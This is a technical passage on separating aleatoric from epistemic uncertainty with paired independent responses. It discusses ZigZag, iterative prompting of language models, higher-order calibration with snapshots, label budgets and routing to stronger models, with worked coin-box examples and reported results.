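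A rule can include random choices, but consulting a search engine or a second model breaks the condition. Such help often lowers the hallucination rate but is not guaranteed to. Including the extra information in the pair predictor's input, and training the predictor to be calibrated with that information included, restores the guarantee.

### Securing independence

Johnson and colleagues compare their method to a randomised controlled trial. By assigning treatments at random, researchers can estimate an average effect without assuming anything about how the treatment works. Similarly, by choosing respondents at random, they can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without assuming anything about how p(y|x) varies. Johnson and colleagues compare Bayesian methods trained on single responses to observational studies, which can work well but fail if their assumptions are wrong.

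Using pairs found in existing data is closer to an observational study than an experiment, and the responses may not be independent. For example, the second person to answer a question on a web forum has probably read the first answer. Randomly assigning annotators doesn't guarantee independence either, because they can still talk to each other.

Several precautions follow from the cases above:

- Draw both respondents at random from a large pool for each input, instead of using fixed teams.
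- Hide the first response from the second respondent, and save both before any discussion or review.
- Collect the two responses in different sessions, unless the model ought to know what a session's participants share.
- Space sensor readings further apart than the disturbances last, and repeat the set-up between readings if errors in it should count as noise.
- Start each language-model sample in a fresh conversation.
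- Keep duplicate answers, and record who gave each response and when.

A large pool is the hardest of these to arrange in fields with few experts. The clinic with two doctors could instead toss a coin to choose who gives each opinion, and sometimes ask the same doctor twice. The covariance would then be the correct 0.04, as long as a doctor who sees a scan again has forgotten the first opinion.

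## What can be done with only one response per input?

Most data sets have one response per input, and a second may be expensive or impossible to get. The obvious workaround is to use the one response twice, as both y1 and y2. Foglia and colleagues prove that a calibrated pair predictor trained on such duplicates, (x, y, y), can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Its covariance is

Cov(y1, y2) = aleatoric part + epistemic part,

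which is the total variance of one response.

Duplicating a response makes y1 and y2 always equal, so the average of y1 × y2 is the average of y². Subtracting the squared mean gives the covariance, which here equals the variance of y. It is 5 instead of 4 for the parcels weighing 8 kg or 12 kg, and 0.25 for coins in both the fair box and the mixed box. Duplication is equivalent to one respondent copying another 100% of the time, so all of the noise is counted as ignorance.

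With labels or texts, the network learns that the second response always matches the first, so it gives p̂(y|y, x) = 1 and the confidence ratio becomes the ordinary probability, p̂(y|x). The true statement "Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters" about digit 236 would have a ratio of 0.0079 instead of 0.93, even though the model had learned the digit. The epistemic variance becomes p̂(1 − p̂), the estimate that Johnson and colleagues used for their plain network.

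The usual checks don't detect when a duplicated label has been used as a second response. A table of duplicated labels is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and held-out duplicates agree with the wrong variance. Mirroring a photograph and reusing its label doesn't help, because the label is still the same draw. Paraphrasing a text response helps a little. If the new wording varies as much as it would between real respondents, the confidence ratio no longer penalises unpredictable wording. But the paraphrase repeats the respondent's choice of what to say, so any noise in that choice is still counted as epistemic uncertainty.

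A useful substitute for y2 must therefore bring in something new, either from an assumption or from other data.

### Feeding a network's own answer back

Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues (2022), in *ZigZag*, proposed a method that trains on single responses and uses the network's own answer as the clue. They add an input for a possible answer to the network's first layer and train it with the loss

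L(f(x, 0), y) + L(f(x, y), y),

where f is the network, L is an ordinary prediction loss and 0 means "no clue". The network thus learns to predict y both without help and when it receives y itself. For a new input, it makes two passes:

1. It predicts y0 = f(x, 0).
2. It predicts y1 = f(x, y0), with its first prediction as the clue.

The distance between y0 and y1 is the uncertainty score.

In training, the clue is always either blank or correct. Durasov and colleagues argue that a wrong y0 therefore gives the network a combination of input and clue unlike any in its training data, so its second prediction is likely to be erratic. They compare this to the way an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly.

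The score predicts errors well. On two sets of small images, its correlation with the actual loss was above 0.9. In six tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs, it came within 0.02 of an ensemble of five networks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ZigZag needs only two passes through one network. On ImageNet, however, both methods were barely better than chance, at 0.54 and 0.56.

None of these tests shows whether the score excludes noise, and Durasov and colleagues say that it also covers aleatoric uncertainty. The assumption that responses are deterministic comes from Foglia and colleagues, who needed it to connect ZigZag to their theory. Without noise, a second response would always equal the first, so (x, y, y) is a genuine pair. Total uncertainty is then entirely epistemic, and the duplication theorem is not a problem. The assumption is reasonable for two of the ZigZag tests,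 in which flow simulators calculated the aerodynamics of wings and cars, but not for the test that predicted people's ages from photographs, because people who look alike can differ in age.

For a process without noise, Foglia and colleagues derive the relation

ZigZag score = |covariance ÷ prediction|.

This supports ZigZag less than it appears to. The derivation assumes a calibrated network that predicts a single value with complete certainty. Such a network is calibrated only if every input in the group really has that value, and then both the covariance and the score are zero.

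If parcels are weighed perfectly but the network can't distinguish 8 kg parcels from 12 kg ones, its best single prediction under squared error is 10 kg. The epistemic variance is 4 kg², so the relation would require the second pass to return 10.4 kg. Training does not push the network towards that output. The network has learned to return 8 when the clue is 8 and 12 when the clue is 12, and the simplest rule that fits both is to repeat the clue. If it follows that rule, it returns 10 when the clue is 10, and the score is zero even though the prediction is wrong by 2 kg for every parcel.

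More generally, a network can minimize the second term of the loss by copying the clue, and a network that copies it perfectly has a score of zero for every input. ZigZag therefore depends on networks copying imperfectly when the clue is wrong. The experiments suggest that they often do, which makes the score a way to find likely errors with little computation, but neither the experiments nor the theory supports using it to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Separating them requires training the network on real pairs of independent responses to the same input.

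### Asking a language model again

With a language model, an earlier answer can go in the prompt as the clue, so the model doesn't need an extra input for it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, use this to estimate epistemic uncertainty without further training. In their method, iterative prompting, the model answers a question, then answers it again with its first answer included in the prompt as a possible answer.

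As with paired responses, the method assumes that true answers to a question are independent, so a model that has learned their distribution should give the same predictions after one of them is added to the prompt. For example, the question "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" has two accepted answers, because granite dominates the continental crust and mafic rocks (dark rocks such as basalt) dominate the oceanic crust. A model that has learned this can give each answer a 50% probability, and adding "granite" to the prompt should not change those probabilities. But if a model hasn't learned whether Marie Curie was born in Poland or France, adding "Poland" to the prompt should raise the probability it gives to Poland.

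The score is the mutual information between the answers, which measures how far the model's joint distribution departs from independence. For two answers, let Q be the model's joint distribution and P the true one. Because P treats the answers as independent, the divergence of Q from P splits into

mutual information in Q + error in the first answer's distribution + error in the second answer's distribution.

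Neither error can be negative, so the mutual information is a lower bound on the divergence. Unlike the earlier lower bound from mutual information, this one requires no calibration. If a model gives each of two answers with 50% probability, then repeats whichever it gave with 82% probability, the mutual information is 0.32 bits. Its joint distribution must diverge from the true one by at least 0.32 bits, whatever that distribution is.

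A low score guarantees nothing. A model that always gives the same wrong answer and ignores its prompt has a mutual information of zero.

A high score can also mislead, because the guarantee covers the joint distribution and not the model's original answer. Suppose the model correctly gives granite and mafic rocks a probability of 0.5 each. When its first answer is included in the prompt, however, it copies that answer 64% of the time and otherwise chooses again with the original probabilities. It then repeats its first answer with probability 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82, so its score is again 0.32 bits. The bound is correct, but the original prediction was perfect and the entire error comes from how the model reacts to the prompt.

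The score would also be high if the model avoided repeating itself. If it always switched between granite and mafic rocks, the mutual information would be one bit. The pair covariance would be negative in this case, which would indicate miscalibration. Mutual information can't show this because it is never negative.

Estimating the score from a few samples adds another problem. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the estimator as

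sum of μ(s) × ln[(μ(s) + γ1) ÷ (μ⊗(s) + γ2)].

Here s runs over the distinct sampled sequences of answers, μ(s) is the estimated probability of a sequence, and μ⊗(s) is what that probability would be if the answers were independent. The constants γ1 and γ2 account for answers that the sample missed. They matter most for questions with many good answers. Suppose we draw ten pairs, all the answers differ, and we estimate probabilities by counting. Each pair then has μ = 0.1 and μ⊗ = 0.01, so without the constants the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. This is the highest score ten pairs can give, and it can occur even if the model generated every answer independently.

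### How well has iterative prompting worked?

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) compared the mutual-information score with five other uncertainty scores. They fed each score to a small network that predicted which of a language model's answers were wrong. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most doubtful answers works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if all the wrong answers are discarded before any correct ones.

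The table gives results for the language model Qwen3-14B on two sets of questions. More than half the questions in AmbigQA are ambiguous, compared with about 16% in TriviaQA.

| Score | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information from iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.204 |
| Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers | 0.421 | 0.641 |
| Highest probability of any sampled answer | 0.483 | 0.738 |
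| Best of the six scores | 0.538 | 0.754 |

Mutual information was almost useless on AmbigQA, where it should have had an advantage. The researchers accepted any valid answer as correct, so a model that knew several good answers would look uncertain by the other scores but should have low mutual information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say the poor result agrees with the 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that ambiguity degrades existing estimators.

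Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the score also ranked last on TriviaQA. When the researchers told the error predictor which questions were ambiguous, the ratio for mutual information rose only to 0.058 on AmbigQA and fell slightly, to 0.196, on TriviaQA.

A third set, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, gave a ratio of −0.160, worse than random. For 82 of the 100 test questions, both "yes" and "no" counted as correct, and the model got only eight wrong. The ratio means little because it depends on where those eight fell in the ranking.

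Predicting errors also differs somewhat from measuring epistemic uncertainty. A score could in principle separate the two kinds of uncertainty and still rank errors poorly, for example if the model were confidently wrong. But a score that predicts errors this badly isn't a practical replacement for a second response.

### Does the model lack knowledge, or is it copying?

A language model may repeat an answer in its prompt because it has learned something from the answer, or because repetition is common in text. Iterative prompting counts both as epistemic uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe the method as assuming that a model ignores the context when its uncertainty is aleatoric.

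*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on this assumption. It tests a similar method on individual tokens (words or parts of words). The method takes a passage whose next token the model is unsure of, adds one of the model's likely guesses, and then repeats the passage. The model should copy the guess if it lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that doesn't know the country should copy "Sweden" from the first passage. After "Vänern is", many continuations are reasonable, so the model should mostly ignore the guess.

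A network can learn this distinction in an artificial task. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100 million parameters on two kinds of yes-or-no question. Each question of the first kind had a fixed answer, while each question of the second kind got a new random answer every time it appeared. Some training prompts included an earlier copy of the question with its answer. The trained network changed its prediction to match that answer for the first kind of question but not for the second.

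This training data contained paired responses. Whenever a random question appeared twice in a prompt, its two answers were independent draws, so the network could learn that copying didn't help. The experiment therefore supports training on pairs more than it supports prompting an ordinary model. Ordinary text also contains several answers to the same question, but many are quotations or copies of each other.

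For real text, nobody knows the true distribution of the next token, so the researchers used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They labeled the smaller model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model gave one token almost all the probability, and aleatoric if the larger model also spread its probability over several tokens. They then measured how well the repetition test separated the two groups, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

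For LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the test scored 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the smaller model's ordinary entropy. For models with 30 and 65 billion parameters, it scored 0.61 against 0.55. The true performance could be somewhat better, because the labels are imperfect and count a fact that neither model knows, such as the population of a remote district, as aleatoric. But a simple classifier trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activations reached 0.94 on the same kind of task, so the model contained far more information about its uncertainty than the repetition test recovered. That classifier learned from the larger model's predictions, which single responses alone don't provide.

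The test's score also depended on formatting. Each copy of the passage began with a marker that normally starts a new document, to suggest that the copies came from separate texts. The test scored 0.68 with this marker, 0.62 with one that normally ends a document, and 0.56 with none, which is no better than ordinary entropy. This makes sense if copying is the problem, because repetition is common within a document and a new document is closer to a second respondent.

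The test failed with Pythia, another family of language models. The models tended to repeat their context word for word regardless of the passage, and the scores were 0.53 or 0.54, no better than those of ordinary entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues could not clearly explain the failure, though they suspect the cause is how Pythia's training data marked the boundaries between documents.

The copying objection is therefore justified. Only some models copy selectively enough to give a useful signal. Testing whether a particular model does requires questions with a known distribution of answers, and the result might not carry over to other questions or prompts.

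Asking the model the same question repeatedly in fresh conversations doesn't make up for the missing second response, because the answers all come from the model's distribution. A model that gives each of two answers 50% of the time will produce matching pairs half the time, whether both answers are good or only one is right and the model hasn't learned which. Only responses from the real process can show whether the model is missing something.

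### Pairing similar inputs

Sometimes the real process has already responded to an input very similar to x, and that response can be used as y2. This assumes that similar inputs have similar response distributions, which is often more plausible than assuming there is no noise.

For numerical responses, half the squared difference between two responses to the same input equals the aleatoric variance on average. If the responses belong to neighbouring inputs x and x′ with equally noisy responses, the average is instead

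aleatoric variance + ½ × (m(x) − m(x′))²,

where m is the true mean response. The extra term is small if m changes slowly. Suppose a thermometer's errors have a variance of 0.25 and the temperature rises by one degree an hour. Readings an hour apart give an estimate of 0.75, three times too high. Readings ten minutes apart give 0.26.

We can estimate the noise variance from single responses at three evenly spaced inputs. We subtract the average of the outer two responses from the middle one, square the difference, and multiply by two thirds. If the trend across the inputs is a straight line, it cancels in the subtraction, and the result equals the noise variance on average. Only curvature in the trend biases the estimate.

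When neighbouring inputs have different mean responses, these estimates of aleatoric uncertainty are too high. Subtracting them from a model's total error, as Lahlou and colleagues do with estimates from real repeats, therefore gives an epistemic estimate that is too low.

The pair covariance has the same bias. Suppose someone lays out the coins from the mixed box in a row so that neighbours are the same kind 90% of the time. A model that isn't given the order still predicts 50% for every coin. Two neighbours both land heads with probability 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.378, so the covariance is 0.128 instead of 0.16. The shortfall of 0.032 is half the average squared difference between neighbours' true probabilities.

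Duplicated responses overstate the epistemic variance and neighbours understate it, so single responses can provide a range. For this row of coins, the epistemic variance must be between 0.128 and 0.25. The lower limit requires only that both neighbours come from the same group, that they are equally representative of it, and that nothing but the inputs links their responses. We could treat the lower limit as a good estimate if we also assumed smoothness, but we can't test that assumption with single responses, because a box in which each coin's true probability varied more would produce the same data.

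The range is useful only if neighbours share something that the model doesn't capture. In an unsorted box, a coin's neighbour is another random coin, so the lower limit is zero. The lower limit is also zero if we choose neighbours by the model's predictions, since the model makes the same prediction for every input in a group. We have to judge similarity by other information, such as the order of the coins.

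Close neighbours are also rare when inputs have many features. A million points spaced evenly along a line of length 1 are a millionth apart. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a million evenly spaced points are about 0.25 apart, because only about four fit along each side. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than that, but two photographs of similar dogs can still differ in the detail that makes one ambiguous.

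Pairing responses whose inputs match exactly avoids the smoothness assumption. Each patient has only one health outcome, but if the input is a short record of age group, sex and diagnosis, many patients will have the same record. The outcomes of two such patients, drawn at random, are two independent responses to that input. Uncertainty due to anything the record leaves out, such as a genetic risk, then counts as aleatoric, even if a blood test could reveal that risk.

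## How many responses per input are worth collecting?

Two responses per input are enough to measure the epistemic variance of a group, but they leave much of the group's make-up unknown. For example, pairs of tosses can't distinguish the mixed box from the box we used earlier to test the hallucination bound. In that second box, which we'll call the lopsided box, 39% of the coins have two tails and the other 61% land heads 82% of the time. A third toss of each coin distinguishes the two boxes.

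| | Mixed box | Lopsided box |
|---|---|---|
| Average of p | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of p² | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average of p³ | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| Three heads in three tosses | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| Two heads | 0.135 | 0.221 |
| One head | 0.135 | 0.049 |
| No heads | 0.365 | 0.394 |

The averages of p, p² and p³ are the first three moments of the box. In general, k tosses per coin determine the first k moments and nothing else. The box of two-headed, two-tailed and fair coins from the discussion of entropy matches the mixed box on the first three moments, so telling them apart takes a fourth toss per coin. No fixed number of tosses is enough to identify the contents of every box. But if we knew a box held only two kinds of coin, three tosses per coin would be enough to work out the two probabilities and the share of one kind.

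### Predicting the whole mixture

To learn the full make-up of each group, Ahdritz and colleagues use a model that outputs a mixture, which is a set of possible response distributions with a weight for each. The correct mixture for the mixed box puts half the weight on a 90% chance of heads and half on a 10% chance. A model is higher-order calibrated if its mixture for each group matches the true response distributions of the inputs in that group. They prove that a model is higher-order calibrated exactly when its estimate of the average aleatoric uncertainty is right for every concave measure of spread, including variance and entropy.

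Nobody can check this standard directly because the true distributions are hidden, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a series of weaker standards. A k-snapshot is a set of k independent responses to the same input, recorded as the share of each response because the order carries no information. For example, one head and one tail make the snapshot "50% heads". A model is kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how often each snapshot occurs in each group. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and with k = 2 it is the calibration on pairs that Johnson and colleagues use.

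One way to meet the standard is to train a network on snapshots, as Johnson and colleagues do with pairs. The other adds a step to an existing classifier:

1. Sort inputs into groups by the classifier's predictions.
2. Collect k responses to each of a number of new inputs in every group.
3. Use the list of snapshots from a group as its predicted mixture.

The second way needs no retraining, so the classifier itself can learn from single responses.

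### Why two responses are enough for variance but not for entropy

A snapshot of k responses provides an estimate of each moment up to the kth. Suppose three tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p give two heads. One of the three possible pairs of tosses is two heads, so the estimate of p² is 1/3. Squaring the share of heads would give 4/9. That method overestimates p² on average, whereas counting pairs is right on average. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted snapshots are within ε of the true ones, its estimate of the ith moment is off by at most iε/2.

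Their Brier measure of aleatoric uncertainty is four times the variance of a toss, 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 4p². Its average depends only on the first two moments of p, so two responses per input (k = 2) are enough. Entropy contains a logarithm, so no finite number of moments gives it exactly. A polynomial in p can approximate it, but a closer approximation needs higher powers of p and therefore more responses per input. In their guarantee, an error of ε in the entropy requires k to grow as (1/ε)^1.39, so halving the error takes about 2.6 times as many responses per input. The polynomials' coefficients also grow quickly and magnify any error in the moments, so the number of inputs in the guarantee grows exponentially with k.

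Learning the whole mixture is harder still. If we treat the snapshots themselves as the mixture, the remaining distance from the truth is at most

number of possible responses ÷ (2√k).

The distance between two mixtures is the smallest average change in the response distributions that would turn one into the other. For coins, a distance of 0.1 means an average change of five percentage points in the chance of heads, and the formula guarantees that distance at k = 100. With ten possible labels, the same guarantee requires k = 2,500.

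Collecting more responses per input also requires more inputs, because more snapshots become possible. With ℓ labels and k responses per input, there are at most ℓ^k snapshots. The exact number is only k + 1 for yes-or-no responses, but for ten labels it is 55 at k = 2, 2,002 at k = 5 and 92,378 at k = 10. With ten labels, the guarantee requires about 8,200 inputs per group at k = 2 and 278,000 at k = 5 to estimate how often each snapshot occurs to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The guarantee doesn't help with texts, where almost every response is different.

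These guarantees are very conservative. For yes-or-no responses, Ahdritz and colleagues require about 74,000 pairs per group to estimate the Brier measure to within 0.1. But the Brier measure is twice the rate at which two responses disagree, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 740 pairs are enough to estimate that rate to within 0.05, and therefore the Brier measure to within 0.1.

### Results on photographs

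Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with at least 50 labels each. They trained an ordinary classifier on 45,000 other photographs, then sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by their most likely class and its probability. They took the snapshots from half of the images and tested the method on the other half. A second experiment used FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, with ten people labelling the expression in each. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and actual entropy of the labels in a group.

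| Responses per image | Error, CIFAR-10H | Error, FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 3 | – | 0.217 |
| 4 | – | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | – |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | – |

More responses per input clearly helped, but two responses were no better than an ensemble of eight networks (0.308) or an epinet (0.307), neither of which needs repeated labels.

That comparison understates how useful pairs are. The researchers computed the entropy of each snapshot as if it were a true distribution. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, and a matching pair has no entropy, so the average for the fair box would be 0.5 bits instead of the correct 1 bit. Part of the error at small k comes from this bias, not from a lack of information in the pairs.

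The bottom rows, however, make the method look more accurate than it is, because the true distribution of a FER+ photograph is defined as the shares of its ten labels, and a snapshot of ten comes from those same labels. The CIFAR-10H figures are also hard to reconcile with the labels' average entropy of 0.17, since a method that always reported zero would have an average error of 0.17 across the images. The trend is more trustworthy than the individual values.

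On FER+, training a network directly on snapshots gave errors of 0.418 at k = 2 and 0.355 at k = 4, both larger than when the extra step was added to a finished classifier. The directly trained networks were slightly more accurate, at about 82% against 80%. The two methods may have used different groups.

The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, but people still recognised them easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous. A few looked clear, such as one of a cat in someone's arms, but had divided the annotators.

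### A test with known probabilities

Even 50 labels per input only estimate the true distribution. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a designed process to generate the outcomes. Each input is a short memo about a simulated case, and a fixed rule turns the facts of the case into a yes-or-no outcome. The memo reveals only some of those facts, but p(y|x) can be calculated exactly from the probabilities of all the cases that would produce the same memo.

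The credit-risk task is to predict whether the company described in a memo will default within a year. In the hardest version, the memo leaves out the company's cash buffer and how much of its debt is due soon. Dai and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to 1,000 memos, sorted memos into ten groups by its predictions, and drew k outcomes, called a snapshot, for each of 2,000 further memos. Following the method of Ahdritz and colleagues, they used the snapshots in each group as that group's predicted mixture.

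At k = 2, this mixture was within 0.017 of the true distribution of snapshots, but 0.144 away from the true mixture. These distances are in the probability of default, so turning the predicted mixture into the true one would mean moving probabilities by 14 percentage points on average. The two targets were themselves 0.145 apart. More memos could reduce the 0.017, but not the gap between the targets. That gap narrowed only with more outcomes per memo, and it fell steadily up to k = 50, the largest value tested.

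Dai and colleagues explain the gap with what is in effect the fair box. Its 2-snapshots are 0%, 50% and 100% heads, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The true mixture puts all its weight on 50%, so the distance is 0.25 even for a model that predicts the snapshots perfectly. The spread of the snapshots includes the noise of the tosses:

variance of the snapshot shares = epistemic variance + aleatoric variance ÷ k.

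For the fair box at k = 2, this is 0 + 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.125. The pair covariance leaves out the second term and gives the correct value, zero. The variance can be zero only if every coin has the same chance of heads, so pairs reveal the whole mixture here. Dai and colleagues accordingly say that the distance between the targets is not a lower limit for every method that uses k labels. Their result is a good reason not to read snapshots as true probabilities, but it does not count against the epistemic variance from a pair predictor.

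### A second response or a new input?

With a fixed budget, collecting a second response for one input means collecting one fewer new input. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied this choice for test sets that compare two yes-or-no classifiers. They proved that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label each for more items is more likely to identify the better classifier than the common practice of collecting several labels per item and keeping the majority label. A numerical search over nearly five billion settings found the same for small budgets.

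Taking a majority vote over three labels per item helps less than labelling three times as many items once each. If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which increases the better classifier's expected lead per item by 32%. Spending the same labels on three times as many items increases the lead by 73% relative to chance variation. The gain from voting with three labels never exceeds 50%. This result may not hold if unlabelled items are expensive or if label errors favour the worse classifier.

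Dorner and Hardt's result doesn't carry over to epistemic uncertainty. One response per item is enough to estimate a classifier's accuracy well, because accuracy is an average over items, but it isn't enough to estimate epistemic variance. Dorner and Hardt also assume that each item has a correct label and that disagreement is noise around it, whereas the goal here is to measure the amount of disagreement. They agree that several labels per item help people understand disagreement, and they recommend collecting them for a small sample before building a large test set.

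Once the budget allows at least two responses per input, the best number of responses per input depends on the group. Suppose we have 1,000 tosses to estimate a box's epistemic variance and already know that the average chance of heads is 50%. The table gives the standard error of the estimate.

| Tosses per coin | Number of coins | Fair box | Mixed box | Box of two-headed, two-tailed and fair coins |
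|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | 500 | 0.0112 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.0079 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0056 | 0.0079 | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0077 | 0.0122 |

All the coins in the fair box are the same, so tossing fewer coins more times each loses nothing. In the last box, some coins are much further from 50% than others, and a sample of 100 may contain too many or too few of those coins. Three tosses per coin is the safest choice across these boxes, and two is at most about 40% worse.

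Unlike a second response, a new input can help the model learn to tell inputs apart and so reduce its epistemic uncertainty. The evidence is mixed on whether new inputs or second responses are better for training. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added label noise to images of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones as the noise increased. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found the opposite for language models with realistic noise.

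However many responses are collected, keeping them separate is better than merging them into a majority label. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that a logistic model trained on separate labels converges to the true probabilities. Training on the majority vote of m labels inflates the model's scores roughly in proportion to √m, which makes the model overconfident.

Ahdritz and colleagues leave open whether it is better to collect more labels per input or to label more inputs. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the budget on single responses for training and collect repeated responses for a smaller set. However, as with second-order Platt scaling, the later step that uses the repeated responses can't distinguish between inputs that get the same prediction from the classifier.

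### Deciding when to consult a stronger model

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the separation to make a decision. For each input, their router can use a cheap model's prediction, consult a stronger model or a human expert, or abstain. Consulting removes only the reducible loss, which for a calibrated model is its epistemic uncertainty. The expected costs are:

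- **Predict:** irreducible loss + reducible loss
- **Consult:** irreducible loss + a fee α
- **Abstain:** a penalty β

The router picks the cheapest. Suppose the loss is squared error, α is 0.05 and β is 0.20.

| | Fair box | Mixed box |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Consult | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Abstain | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The right choice is to abstain for the fair box and consult for the mixed one. A router that used only total uncertainty would treat both boxes the same.

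The router estimates both losses from stored snapshots for each group. It uses the fees and the loss function only in the final comparison, so a user can change them without retraining anything. Peale and colleagues prove that if the predicted mixtures are within ε of the true ones and the loss never exceeds B, the router's average cost is at most Bε above that of the best router that uses only the cheap model's prediction.

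The number of responses matters here too. In their experiments, Peale and colleagues treated each snapshot as the true distribution, which makes irreducible loss look too small and reducible loss too large. With two tosses per coin, the fair box would seem to have 0.125 of each kind of loss. Consulting would then appear to have a total loss of 0.175 and would be chosen, although its true total is 0.30. They recommend the corrected estimates of Ahdritz and colleagues when k is small. With that correction, two responses are enough for squared error.

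On a simulated task with 100 responses to each calibration input, the router clearly beat one that ranked inputs by total uncertainty. It was also tested on CIFAR-10H and on two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and ChaosNLI, in which people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. On these real data sets, the router did much better than the simple ranking only when the cheap model was miscalibrated. Ordinary calibration removed most of that advantage, and both methods then came close to the best result possible with those groups.

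This is because reducible and total loss rose and fell together across the groups, so ranking by either gave nearly the same order. Peale and colleagues connect this pattern to the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between aleatoric and epistemic estimates. They suspect it comes more from the training process or the grouping than from the data, because irreducible loss varied from input to input.

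Grouping by the model's prediction can hide the difference that the router uses. If equal numbers of coins from the fair and mixed boxes form one group, the average irreducible loss is 0.17 and the average reducible loss is 0.08. The lowest-cost choice is then to abstain on every coin, at a cost of 0.20, whereas separate groups would lower the average cost to 0.17. In one simulation, ten groups based on the input allowed better decisions than 30 groups based on the prediction.

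The flexibility was more useful on the real data. On SNLI, a competing router trained to predict reducible log loss did about as well when log loss was the target, but got worse when the target was changed to quite different losses. Also on SNLI, with α fixed at 0.05 and β between 0.1 and 0.8, the three-way choice achieved a lower cost than a router that could only predict or consult, or only predict or abstain. In all these tests, however, the "stronger model" was the recorded distribution of human labels. A real model would make mistakes, so consulting it would reduce the cost by less.
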